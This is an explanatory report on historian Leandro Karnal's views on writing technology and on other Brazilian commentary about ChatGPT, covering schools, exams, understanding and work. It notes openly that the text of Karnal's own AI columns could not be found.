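# Leandro Karnal's Estadão columns on ChatGPT and generative AI

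## Leandro Karnal and his newspaper columns on AI

Leandro Karnal is a Brazilian historian, lecturer and television commentator who writes columns for *O Estado de S. Paulo*, the São Paulo daily usually called Estadão. Some of his columns discuss ChatGPT, the chatbot that the American company OpenAI released on 30 November 2022, and generative AI more broadly. Generative AI is software that produces new text, images or sound using patterns learned from many examples.

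Karnal's columns on AI reportedly begin in late 2022. Research for this report turned up no full or partial text of any of them, and no title or summary with a date attached. It also turned up no Estadão page showing when his column started, how often it appears or in which section. This gap in the research is not evidence that Karnal wrote little about AI. His career is much better documented, as are some opinions about writing and technology that he gave years before ChatGPT existed.

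### From colonial religion to the lecture circuit

Karnal was born in 1963 in São Leopoldo, in the far south of Brazil. He earned his first degree in history at Unisinos, the Jesuit university there, and his doctorate at the University of São Paulo in 1994. His thesis, *Teatro da Fé* ("Theatre of Faith"), compared religious representation in Brazil and Mexico in the sixteenth century. He returned to the Americas and religion in later books on the conquest of Mexico, the formation of the United States and, in *Pecar e perdoar* (2014), sin and forgiveness.

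Karnal had an ordinary research career before most Brazilians knew who he was, and he taught at the State University of Campinas (Unicamp) until 2019. Unicamp's *Leandro Karnal exposes violent roots of Brazilian society* (2017) introduces him as a professor with a doctorate. It mentions his history of the United States and *Conversations with a Young Professor*, whose title points to his other long-standing interest, the training of teachers. *Leandro Karnal*, from the project records of São Paulo's state research foundation, FAPESP, places him in Unicamp's Institute of Philosophy and Human Sciences and lists 20 completed scholarships linked to his name.

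Karnal became known to the wider public as a popular lecturer on philosophy and ethics. He also wrote books with other well-known speakers, including the philosophers Mario Sergio Cortella and Luiz Felipe Pondé, and in 2020 he became a co-host of *CNN Tonight*, a nightly commentary programme on CNN Brasil. He writes about language models as a historian and teacher, not as a computing specialist, so his opinion carries some weight on what happened when earlier tools arrived in schools, but less on how the software works.

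### Pens, tablets and the reader of Vieira

In May 2015 Karnal returned to Unisinos to give a lecture to about a thousand trainee teachers on why they should stay in the profession. Before the lecture he gave a long interview, mostly about politics and education, to IHU On-Line (2015), a publication of the university's humanities institute. The interview contains fairly detailed opinions on what happens to writing when the tools change, though it is neither a column nor about AI.

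The subject came up while Karnal was complaining about thirty-year-old doctoral students who still misplaced the grave accent, a mistake he traced to some teacher in the fifth or sixth year of school. He then wondered whether the mistake mattered. He said formal writing was declining everywhere because people were learning to communicate without it, and that they might soon not need to write at all. The interviewer asked whether he really thought that was possible, and he said yes.

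As evidence, Karnal offered an anecdote about a school in the United States where children learned to read and write on tablets and no longer used pens. A teacher asked how the children would write if they had no tablet, and was told that they would do what she did when she had no pen, which was not write. Karnal also said that when the ballpoint arrived in Brazil after the Second World War, banks refused cheques written with one because they did not trust the pen. He had learned to write with a fountain pen and missed the feel of it, a regret he attributed to growing old.

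Karnal would not call this a decline of knowledge. He thought generations speak of decline when they fail to find their own values in the next one, and he mentioned Nicholas Carr, whose book *The Shallows* argues that the internet weakens sustained reading, as one such critic. He said "categorically" that his students of 2015 were as intelligent as those of 1985, but that their kind of intelligence had changed. They could take in many things at once and found it increasingly hard to stay with one. "The reader of Vieira disappears", he said, referring to António Vieira, the seventeenth-century Jesuit famous for long and intricate sermons.

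Karnal supported this with literary history. He argued that the novel spread because the European middle class had neither the education nor the time for the *Iliad*, and that the short story later gained ground because readers no longer had time for novels. Nobody is smarter or duller for reading one form instead of another. This history is simplified, since people went on reading very long novels well after the short story was established, and it supports only half of his claim. A change in literary taste is little evidence of whether students who cannot concentrate on a single page have lost something. Karnal seems to have recognized this. He wanted students who could send a good WhatsApp message and also read a passage of *Os Lusíadas*, the Portuguese national epic of 1572, but he admitted that he did not know whether such students were still possible.

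He was less relaxed about schools. He called the classroom perhaps the most archaic space people have made, because a visitor from the thirteenth century would recognise a lesson at once but find the Catholic Mass much changed. But he said a school that only repeats the speed and brevity of the screen is useless, because the world already supplies plenty of both. Pupils have to learn to pick out what is correct in the mass of information online, and he thought only a school could teach them that, since neither the computer nor their friends would.

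Without a later text to confirm it, this doesn't carry over very far to ChatGPT. People who use a ballpoint or a tablet still compose the text themselves, as did users of the computer Karnal described in 2015, which he called a box of information from which the pupil takes what he wants. ChatGPT can draft the essay, so a person could easily be unconcerned about the tablet and still object to the chatbot. The interview is good evidence of how he argued about writing tools seven years before ChatGPT, and of his liking for old examples that make a new alarm look familiar.

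### The crônica

Brazilian newspapers have their own genre of column, the crônica, a short personal essay that mixes observation, anecdote and opinion. The nineteenth-century novelist Machado de Assis wrote them for the Rio papers, and Rubem Braga built most of his reputation on them in the twentieth century. A crônica may start from a news item or a chat in a lift. It is only a few hundred words long, and readers don't expect footnotes.

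Two pieces from *Correio Braziliense*, the main daily in Brasília, show how newspaper columns handle AI, though neither is by Karnal. In *Inteligência natural*, Seabra (2024) describes quickly needing a short biography of a politician who had just died. A colleague suggested an AI application. The text it produced looked correct but was chaotic underneath, which Seabra noticed only because he already knew something about the man. He then discusses the difference between information and knowledge. The anecdote is modest evidence, one journalist's experience with one request, and the general reflection goes well beyond it, so a reader may still want an argument for that reflection.

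The other piece, published in Correio Braziliense in 2024, is mostly playful. The writer remembers a cultured friend who used to say the early internet would not last, recounts the fear that machines have caused since the Industrial Revolution, and then decides to interview ChatGPT, on the grounds that some people interview the dead. The writer introduces the program as "the only reliable source" on the future of AI, which is a joke rather than a view about the reliability of chatbots. Just before that line, the writer says the one certain thing is that people, unlike the dinosaurs, will manage once again. This is probably both a forecast and a bit of cheer before the joke, and the only reason the piece gives for it is that people managed before.

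Karnal's columns need to be read with the same care. An aside in a crônica may be something he believes or a pose he drops two lines later, and a single sentence on a quotation site loses the context that would show which. Not every newspaper column is a crônica, and the same columnist may argue a case straightforwardly the following week. Karnal's own advice on reading, which he gave IHU On-Line when discussing Marx and Foucault, applies well enough here. He said that one must first do the work of reading the author, and only then can one take the text apart within its own moment. He was complaining about academics who cite *Capital* as an authority instead of as one man's attempt to understand his time.

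### What ChatGPT is and how it reached Brazil

ChatGPT runs on a language model, a program trained to predict the next piece of a text, which may be a word or a fragment of one. During training, the program is given a stretch of text and assigns each piece in its vocabulary a probability of coming next. A procedure then adjusts the program's billions of internal numbers so that the piece that actually came next would have received a slightly higher probability. Through repetition over an enormous amount of text, the program learns many regularities of grammar, style and fact. Pesquisa FAPESP (2023), the research foundation's magazine, described the underlying method for Brazilian readers as deep neural networks, loosely inspired by the nervous system, which extract patterns from large volumes of data.

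The model treats a question as the start of a text and calculates probabilities for what comes next. It picks one piece, adds it to the end, and repeats the process until the answer is complete. OpenAI trained the model further on sample answers written by people and on people's rankings of its replies, so that it would respond to a request instead of continuing it. The version released in 2022 had no access to the web and did not check its sentences against a source. A program of this kind can therefore produce a biography like the one Seabra received, in which the sentences are well formed but the facts are jumbled.

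For most of the public, the novelty of ChatGPT was that anyone could talk to it, in Portuguese, about nearly anything. Until then, Pesquisa FAPESP wrote in March 2023, AI had seemed to affect only repetitive tasks. Now a machine was doing what looked like the work of journalists, teachers and students. The magazine said it was too early to know how much would change, though it expected new search engines and better voice assistants. It also quoted Jeff Hancock, a Stanford professor who studies how AI affects communication between people, who spoke of "a whole new world of communication".

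Schools were the first to feel the effects of ChatGPT. In January 2023 Yoshida, in *O ChatGPT poderia passar no Enem*, reported that the program was said to have scored 614 points on the latest Enem, the national exam that Brazilians take at the end of secondary school and that many universities use for admission. Yoshida suggested that such tools might become as ordinary as the calculator, Google or satellite navigation, a comparison similar to Karnal's with the ballpoint pen. By 2025, *Por uma Revisão Crítica do Uso de Inteligência Artificial na Educação*, a critical review by the Unicamp scholar Lima-Lopes, treated language models as an established part of everyday conversation, the mass media and teaching.

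O Estado de São Paulo's unsigned editorial *Inteligência artificial desafia a educação* (2023) appeared on 9 February, ten weeks after ChatGPT's release. It argued that systems able to write text would put the traditional assessment of students in doubt, and that banning ChatGPT or switching to oral examinations would only be a palliative against the coming revolution. The editorial states the newspaper's position, and the fact that Karnal writes for the paper does not show that he agreed with it.

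## How Karnal places generative AI in history and what he says machines can do

Karnal's view of ChatGPT's place in history is unknown without the text of his columns. The closest substitute is his 2015 interview with IHU On-Line, where he argued from the history of pens and tablets. He was not discussing generative AI, so the interview does not give his opinion of ChatGPT. Other Brazilian writers applied the same kind of argument to ChatGPT, but it has weak points whoever makes it.

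### From the ballpoint to the chatbot

Karnal never set out the argument formally, but it goes roughly like this. New writing tools alarmed people in the past, and much of the alarm came from attachment to the tools and values they had grown up with. The young people who took up the new tools turned out to be no less intelligent. So anyone alarmed by the next tool should suspect that their alarm comes from the same attachment.

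The argument applies to ChatGPT only if a program that writes resembles a pen or a tablet in the respect that matters. This is hard to accept, because the person holding a pen does all the composing. Yoshida's comparison with the calculator is better, since a calculator does the sum itself.

Research on calculators in schools is fairly reassuring. In 1986 the education researchers Ray Hembree and Donald Dessart pooled 79 studies and found that pupils who used calculators alongside ordinary lessons generally kept their pencil-and-paper skills, except in fourth grade, where sustained use seemed to hold back average pupils. One plausible reading is that calculators do some harm to people still learning arithmetic but little to those who already know it. If writing works the same way, a professor who drafts a letter with ChatGPT has less to worry about than a twelve-year-old who has never written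 an essay without it.

Even the calculator is an imperfect comparison. A teacher who wants to test arithmetic can ask the class to put calculators away, and most other subjects are unaffected. But schools use written work to test history, literature and philosophy as well as writing, so a program that produces essays interferes with all of them. O Estado de São Paulo was considering this problem in its February 2023 editorial, which described a system able to write on varied subjects with detailed explanations and background.

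The Correio Braziliense crônica of February 2024 makes a broader version of the argument, about work. It argues that when machines replaced manual labour in the Industrial Revolution, workers had to learn to do other things, "less mechanical, more creative". Computers then changed almost everything, and it predicts that AI will change even more and people will manage again. But workers adapted before by moving towards creative work, and generative AI produces text, images and music. Pesquisa FAPESP had noted this change a year earlier, when it observed that the effects of AI had until then seemed confined to repetitive tasks. People may well find other kinds of work, but the Industrial Revolution gives no indication of what they will be.

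"People will manage" also doesn't specify which people. Most English handloom weavers did not move on to more creative work when power looms arrived. Their earnings fell for decades, and many of the better jobs went to people born later. The crônica contrasts humans with the dinosaurs, which is a very low standard, since a society can avoid extinction while a great many of its members do badly.

### Which alarms people remember

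Arguments of this kind rely on old warnings that now look silly, which are a biased sample. A bank that turned away a cheque because of the pen makes a good story. Yandell Henderson, a Yale physiologist, correctly warned in 1925 that leaded petrol would gradually poison the public, but nobody tells that story to calm people down about a new technology. Warnings that come true tend to become regulations or common knowledge, and people stop thinking of them as technology scares. To learn how often such warnings are wrong, one would have to collect them before knowing how they turned out.

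Some of the warnings that seem silly now were reasonable too. Early ballpoints leaked, and their ink could smudge and fade, which was a decent reason not to want one used on a cheque. If that was what bothered the Brazilian banks in Karnal's story, they were right about the pens of the time, and the problem went away because manufacturers improved the ink, not because people got used to it.

The Correio Braziliense piece gives an odd example, a friend of the writer who said the early internet would not last. She was wrong because she underestimated the technology, so her mistake is a reason to take AI seriously, but it doesn't support the idea that things will turn out fine.

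What Karnal said in 2015 gives him a good reply. He accepted that the reader of Vieira was disappearing and denied only that this made the students of 2015 less intelligent than those of 1985, so he was not claiming that the old warnings were all false. Similarly, in Plato's *Phaedrus*, an Egyptian king objects that writing will weaken people's memories. The king was probably right, as few people now memorise long poems, but hardly anyone would give up writing to get the skill back. On this view, people have historically judged losses badly while living through them, which can be true even if most of the warnings were accurate.

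If some of the losses are real, though, we need a way to tell which ones matter, and the ballpoint example doesn't provide one. The closest Karnal comes to a standard in the interview is his wish for students who could write a good WhatsApp message and also read *Os Lusíadas*. By that standard, ChatGPT would be harmless to a pupil who can still follow a difficult page and write one unaided. Testing pupils would show whether they can.

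People who want to resist a technology can also draw on history. In *'Hype da IA' não pode rebaixar o pensamento humano*, Roque (2026) uses it to argue that no technological destiny is inevitable.

### What machines can do, and whether they understand

Some statements about machines concern performance, or what a machine can produce or do, and anyone can test them by looking at results. Others concern experience, or whether the machine feels or understands anything, and results alone don't settle those. The same sentence can be read either way. "ChatGPT doesn't know what it's talking about" can mean that it gets facts wrong, or that it doesn't understand even the facts it gets right. Better answers would refute only the first claim.

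In the 2015 interview, Karnal said that neither the computer nor a pupil's friends would teach the pupil to pick out what is correct online, and that only a school could. He must have been talking about what computers do rather than whether they have minds, because he said the same of friends, who do have minds.

The remark was a reasonable description of computers in 2015, when search engines returned a list of pages and users had to do most of the judging themselves. It no longer holds in its simple form, because a chatbot in 2026 can compare two accounts, explain why one looks doubtful and set the pupil an exercise on it.

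The point still has some merit, because a pupil also has to know when to doubt the chatbot. Chatbots still get some things wrong, and rare mistakes are easier to miss, since a pupil who has had twenty good answers in a row has little reason to check the next one.

Columns from ChatGPT's first months should be judged by what people knew then, and Yoshida's Enem figures from January 2023 are a useful record of that. Out of 45 questions in each area, ChatGPT got 40 right in the human sciences (which include Karnal's subject), 30 in languages, 26 in the natural sciences and 18 in mathematics. Some of this unevenness is less visible in the estimated scores, such as 592 in mathematics and 604 in languages, because the Enem scores each area on its own scale.

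The overall figure of 614 is weaker evidence than it looks because it averages five scores, one of which, 500 out of 1,000 for the essay, appears to be assumed. With 900 for the essay, the average would have been 694. The best-known Brazilian figure about ChatGPT that month therefore provided almost no evidence of how well it wrote, which was what worried the schools.

The evidence supported a columnist who wrote in early 2023 that ChatGPT was poor at mathematics, but the same claim would be badly wrong about the best systems now. In July 2025, systems from Google DeepMind and OpenAI each solved five of the six problems at the International Mathematical Olympiad, enough for a gold medal, and later systems are stronger. The Olympiad sets new problems every year, so these results also make it hard to maintain that AI only repeats what people have already written. One can still call the solutions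 recombinations of known ideas, but most human proofs would fit that description too.

None of this bears directly on experience. The classic argument here is the Chinese room, which the American philosopher John Searle published in 1980. A person who knows no Chinese sits in a room and follows a rulebook for answering Chinese messages. The answers convince a Chinese speaker outside, but the person inside understands none of them. Searle concluded that running a program is not enough for understanding, however good the output. Critics reply that the whole system of person and rulebook might understand Chinese even though the person doesn't. A higher exam score would not change either side's mind. People disagree about which internal processes understanding requires, and they would have to settle that before evidence about what happens inside a model could change either side's mind.

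A chatbot's own statements are also poor evidence of whether it has feelings or thoughts, because it learned from text in which people describe theirs and can produce similar descriptions either way. The Correio Braziliense writer jokes about this before quoting ChatGPT, hesitating over whether to call it he, she or a gender-neutral "elu", deciding that it has earned quotation marks, and admitting to having done the interview without looking it in the eye.

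## How readers and other Brazilian commentators responded

Searches, which did not cover exam papers or teaching materials, found no letter, article or study responding to any of Karnal's columns on AI. Other Brazilians wrote about the same questions, some in the same newspaper, but not in reply to him. Their views can be compared only with what he told IHU On-Line in 2015.

### Letters to the newspaper

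Valdemar Setzer, of the University of São Paulo's institute of mathematics and statistics, often writes to Estadão's readers' letters section, Fórum dos Leitores. His collection, *Cartas enviadas por Valdemar W. Setzer ao Fórum dos Leitores* (Setzer, 2025), lists 18 published letters, nearly all from 2021 onwards, and others that the print edition left out. He likes to answer the paper's writers by name. Karnal isn't among those he answers in these letters, though Setzer says he couldn't find all the letters he sent.

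On 10 February 2023, the day after the editorial on ChatGPT and schools, the paper printed his remark that Brazil's presidents had been so bad that even a computer would govern better. He had adapted it from his earlier joke about tablets for pupils, which said that teaching was so bad that even a computer taught better.

A more serious letter, from May 2024, did not appear in the print edition. In it, Setzer corrected an article that said people cannot always explain an algorithm's decisions. He objected that computers make logical choices and only humans make conscious decisions. He added that a deep neural network calculates millions of parameters during training, so nobody can ever examine them all to understand how it works, and that the great danger is letting such systems decide things about people. That danger doesn't depend on whether computers are conscious, since someone refused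 a loan by a program nobody can explain has a fair complaint either way. But Setzer overstates how hard networks are to understand, because researchers can sometimes work out what part of a network does without examining every parameter.

Setzer comes closest to Karnal's subject in a March 2024 letter about children and screens, which supported Luciana Garbin, an Estadão columnist who had recommended reading for the young. He wrote that children should never use devices with screens and adolescents should start as late as possible, because the devices are designed to distract and weaken the concentration that reading builds. Karnal had noticed the same problem with concentration in 2015, but he wanted schools to teach pupils to judge what they found online, whereas Setzer would keep devices from them until they could. In a 2018 letter, Setzer said that using technology well takes a great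 deal of knowledge, discernment and self-control, which children develop slowly. This argument is convincing for a seven-year-old but less so for a sixteen-year-old, who needs access to online material to practise judging it.

Setzer titled the letter on screens "Digital cretins", but the paper printed it as "Encouraging reading" and trimmed the text a little. Editors select and edit the letters they print, so even a large number of published letters about Karnal would be a poor guide to what his readers thought.

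### Homework

In its February 2023 editorial, O Estado de São Paulo reported that public schools in New York and Seattle had already banned ChatGPT, and that American universities were replacing take-home work with oral exams, handwritten texts and tests in class. It called these measures palliatives. It also reported teachers' suggestion to set more complex questions that required analysis and lay outside the program's repertoire. A lecturer in information systems had pointed out that ChatGPT's data stopped in 2021, so it could not yet deal with recent events.

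The measures that the newspaper thought superficial have remained more effective than the clever questions. Chatbots can now search the web and are good at analysis, but an essay handwritten under supervision still shows what the pupil can do because it doesn't rely on weaknesses in chatbots. The editorial also hoped for software that would identify machine-written text. OpenAI released a detector in January 2023 but withdrew it that July because it was not accurate enough.

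In March 2023, the Instituto Humanitas Unisinos, which had interviewed Karnal eight years earlier, published a more combative view on its site. Cava Rodrigues (2023), a writer with degrees in engineering and law, answered the linguist Noam Chomsky, who had attacked ChatGPT in the *New York Times* with two co-authors. Chomsky regarded the program as a triumph of plagiarism. Cava Rodrigues agreed that millions of students were using it for homework, but took this as evidence that schools should reconsider the homework, not that the program was amoral or that the students were immoral.

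This is consistent with Karnal's complaint about archaic classrooms. The editorial is closer to him on teachers. It said they could use ChatGPT as a starting point for planning lessons, but that it could not replace them "for now". Karnal put no such time limit on his own claim about schools in 2015.

### Are good answers enough?

Most of Cava Rodrigues's article is about whether it matters that a language model doesn't understand what it writes. Chomsky had said that such programs only apply brute-force statistics to enormous amounts of data. Cava Rodrigues was willing to let people say this, but he argued that if a well-informed person cannot tell the program's answers from a human's, the difference is irrelevant. He also argued that the program's degree of consciousness, whatever it may be, cannot discredit its results.

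Cava Rodrigues also criticized Chomsky's method. Chomsky and his co-authors had said that ChatGPT would misunderstand "John is too stubborn to talk to", which means that other people can't reason with John. According to Cava Rodrigues, many people then tried the sentence and ChatGPT usually got it right. He compared Chomsky to the Jesuits who accused Galileo without looking through the telescope. The criticism is fair, since the claim was about ChatGPT's performance and could be checked in a minute.

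The general rule is harder to accept, because whether a difference matters depends on the purpose. Someone who needs a contract summarised may not care who or what wrote the summary. A teacher who sets an essay mostly wants evidence that the pupil can write one, and of two identical essays, only the one the pupil wrote provides it. So although judging by results is a sensible way to assess a chatbot, it is a bad way to assess a pupil who has used one. When Karnal wished in 2015 for students who could read *Os Lusíadas*, he was concerned with what the students themselves could do.

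Roque, a historian of science at the Federal University of Rio de Janeiro, objects to judging by results for a different reason. In 1950 the British mathematician Alan Turing dismissed the question "can machines think?" as not worth discussing and replaced it with a game in which a jury reads answers from a hidden person and a hidden machine and tries to tell which is which. He predicted that by the end of the century people could speak of machines thinking without expecting anyone to object. Roque believes this is now happening, and that people are losing interest in what thinking is and beginning to measure their own intelligence by what machines can do. She calls this "Turing's demon", after the evil genius that Descartes imagined deceiving him.

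One of Roque's examples is the self-driving lorry, which people now treat as a feat of artificial intelligence, although until recently nobody thought driving required much intelligence. The example could also mean that driving was always harder than it looked, and that people learned this only when they tried to automate it. Turing predicted a change in how people would talk, but he didn't predict that they would stop arguing about thought, and Roque and others still do.

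Roque's warning does apply to Karnal's defence of his students, though. She accepts that concepts change their meaning, but wants people to notice when the new meaning is less demanding. Saying that the students of 2015 were as intelligent as those of 1985 is less reassuring if "intelligent" no longer includes the ability to keep concentrating on a difficult page.

The two are closer on how to read old texts. Karnal wanted readers to judge a text within its own moment, and Roque warns against applying today's terms to Turing, who never used the phrase "artificial intelligence". She writes that John McCarthy included it in his proposal for a 1956 conference at Dartmouth College to make the invitation more attractive. She then describes the field's cycles of excitement and disappointment. Early programs did well at games and symbolic mathematics in the 1960s, criticism reduced enthusiasm in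 1973, and broken promises led to another retreat in the 1980s.

This history supports her case against inevitability, but it does not support a forecast of another collapse. The earlier collapses came after methods had stopped producing results, so anyone predicting another would have to show that the same is true of today's methods.

### Why the machine offends people

Karnal thought that people speak of decline when they fail to find their own values in the next generation. Cava Rodrigues considered and rejected a similar explanation for Chomsky's objections, that he belonged to an old guard who could no longer follow the young. The mathematics behind language models goes back to Claude Shannon's 1948 theory of communication, which predates Chomsky's first academic work, and Chomsky had already made the same objections at a symposium for MIT's 150th anniversary, long before ChatGPT. So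 at least one prominent critic was not reacting to unfamiliar technology. He may still have been wrong, but showing that requires answering his objections.

Santaella and Kaufman (2024), in *A inteligência artificial generativa como quarta ferida narcísica do humano*, trace the uproar to human pride. They start from a short essay, written during the First World War, in which Freud said that science had dealt human self-love three blows: Copernicus removed the Earth from the centre of the universe, Darwin gave people animal ancestors, and psychoanalysis showed that the conscious mind is not master in its own house. Santaella and Kaufman add generative AI as a fourth blow, because it can use language and hold a conversation, abilities that people had regarded as theirs alone.

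They use this to explain why the image generators of 2022 caused less commotion than ChatGPT did a few months later. Everybody uses language, while pictures mattered mainly to artists, designers and others who make them for a living. This explanation is plausible, but ChatGPT was also free, easy to use and immediately useful to students with homework.

ChatGPT doesn't quite fit Freud's list. Copernicus and Darwin corrected old mistakes, since the Earth had never been at the centre and people had always descended from other animals, whereas ChatGPT was something new that a company had built. Santaella and Kaufman have a partial answer in the work of Bruce Mazlish, who argued in 1993 that the supposed gulf between humans and machines is also an illusion, because humans developed together with their tools. On that reading, belief in the gulf is as old a mistake as the others, and ChatGPT has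 only made it harder to ignore.

They also take from Mazlish a distinction between machines that extend the muscles, like those in the factory in Chaplin's *Modern Times*, and machines that extend the senses and the mind, from the camera through television and the computer to ChatGPT. If the distinction holds, the history of factory machinery is a doubtful guide to chatbots. Karnal's ballpoint doesn't fit easily into either group, but the tablets in his story clearly belong in the second, so he could accept the distinction and still use the tablets as evidence.

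The article is weakest in its treatment of people who disagree. It suggests that those who flatly declare AI unintelligent may be protecting their self-esteem, and it is right that they seldom define intelligence. But the article also says that ChatGPT regurgitates combinations of human texts and cannot act until a user prompts it. These are presumably meant as statements about how the program works that have nothing to do with pride, and anyone the article diagnoses can say the same of their own view. Karnal's remark about generations has the same problem.

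### What is left for people

The Estadão editorial of February 2023 ended hopefully. It said that AI could serve lazy students but could also save professionals time on routine tasks, leaving them free to create, "the true vocation of human intelligence".

Cruz (2026), a columnist at the Curitiba newspaper *Gazeta do Povo*, was much less sure by June 2026. *A inteligência artificial será melhor que os humanos (se deixarmos)* describes his conversation with a colleague about which jobs will disappear. He expects higher productivity, but also unemployment for those who cannot make themselves indispensable. Readers can still spot an advertisement made with AI, he writes, but the quality has improved enormously in a short time. He thinks artists and designers can still appeal to human sensibility, but doubts they will be able to for long.

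Cruz grants that a language model asked for a novel in the style of Tolstoy might not produce anything as good as *Anna Karenina*, but he has no doubt that the result would pass for Tolstoy. Karnal had worried instead about readers who no longer had time for long books. Karnal's explanation of alarm doesn't fit Cruz well either, since Cruz isn't nostalgic for the fountain pen. He opens with C. S. Lewis's remark that man's power over nature is really power that some men exercise over others, and his fears about jobs are fears of that power.

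Passing for Tolstoy is a limited achievement in one way, because it depends on Tolstoy's own work. Roque makes a similar distinction in mathematics between solving problems and inventing them. In April 2026 she called AI an excellent solver that was still far from inventing good problems, and she proposed the same test for the arts. AI systems have since solved many famous open problems in mathematics, far beyond the school olympiads she had in mind, but people had posed those problems. The distinction is not very sharp, because finding a long proof usually requires thinking of intermediate questions that nobody had asked before. Her test would also be slow to apply, because mathematicians often need years of work on a problem to find out whether it was a good one.
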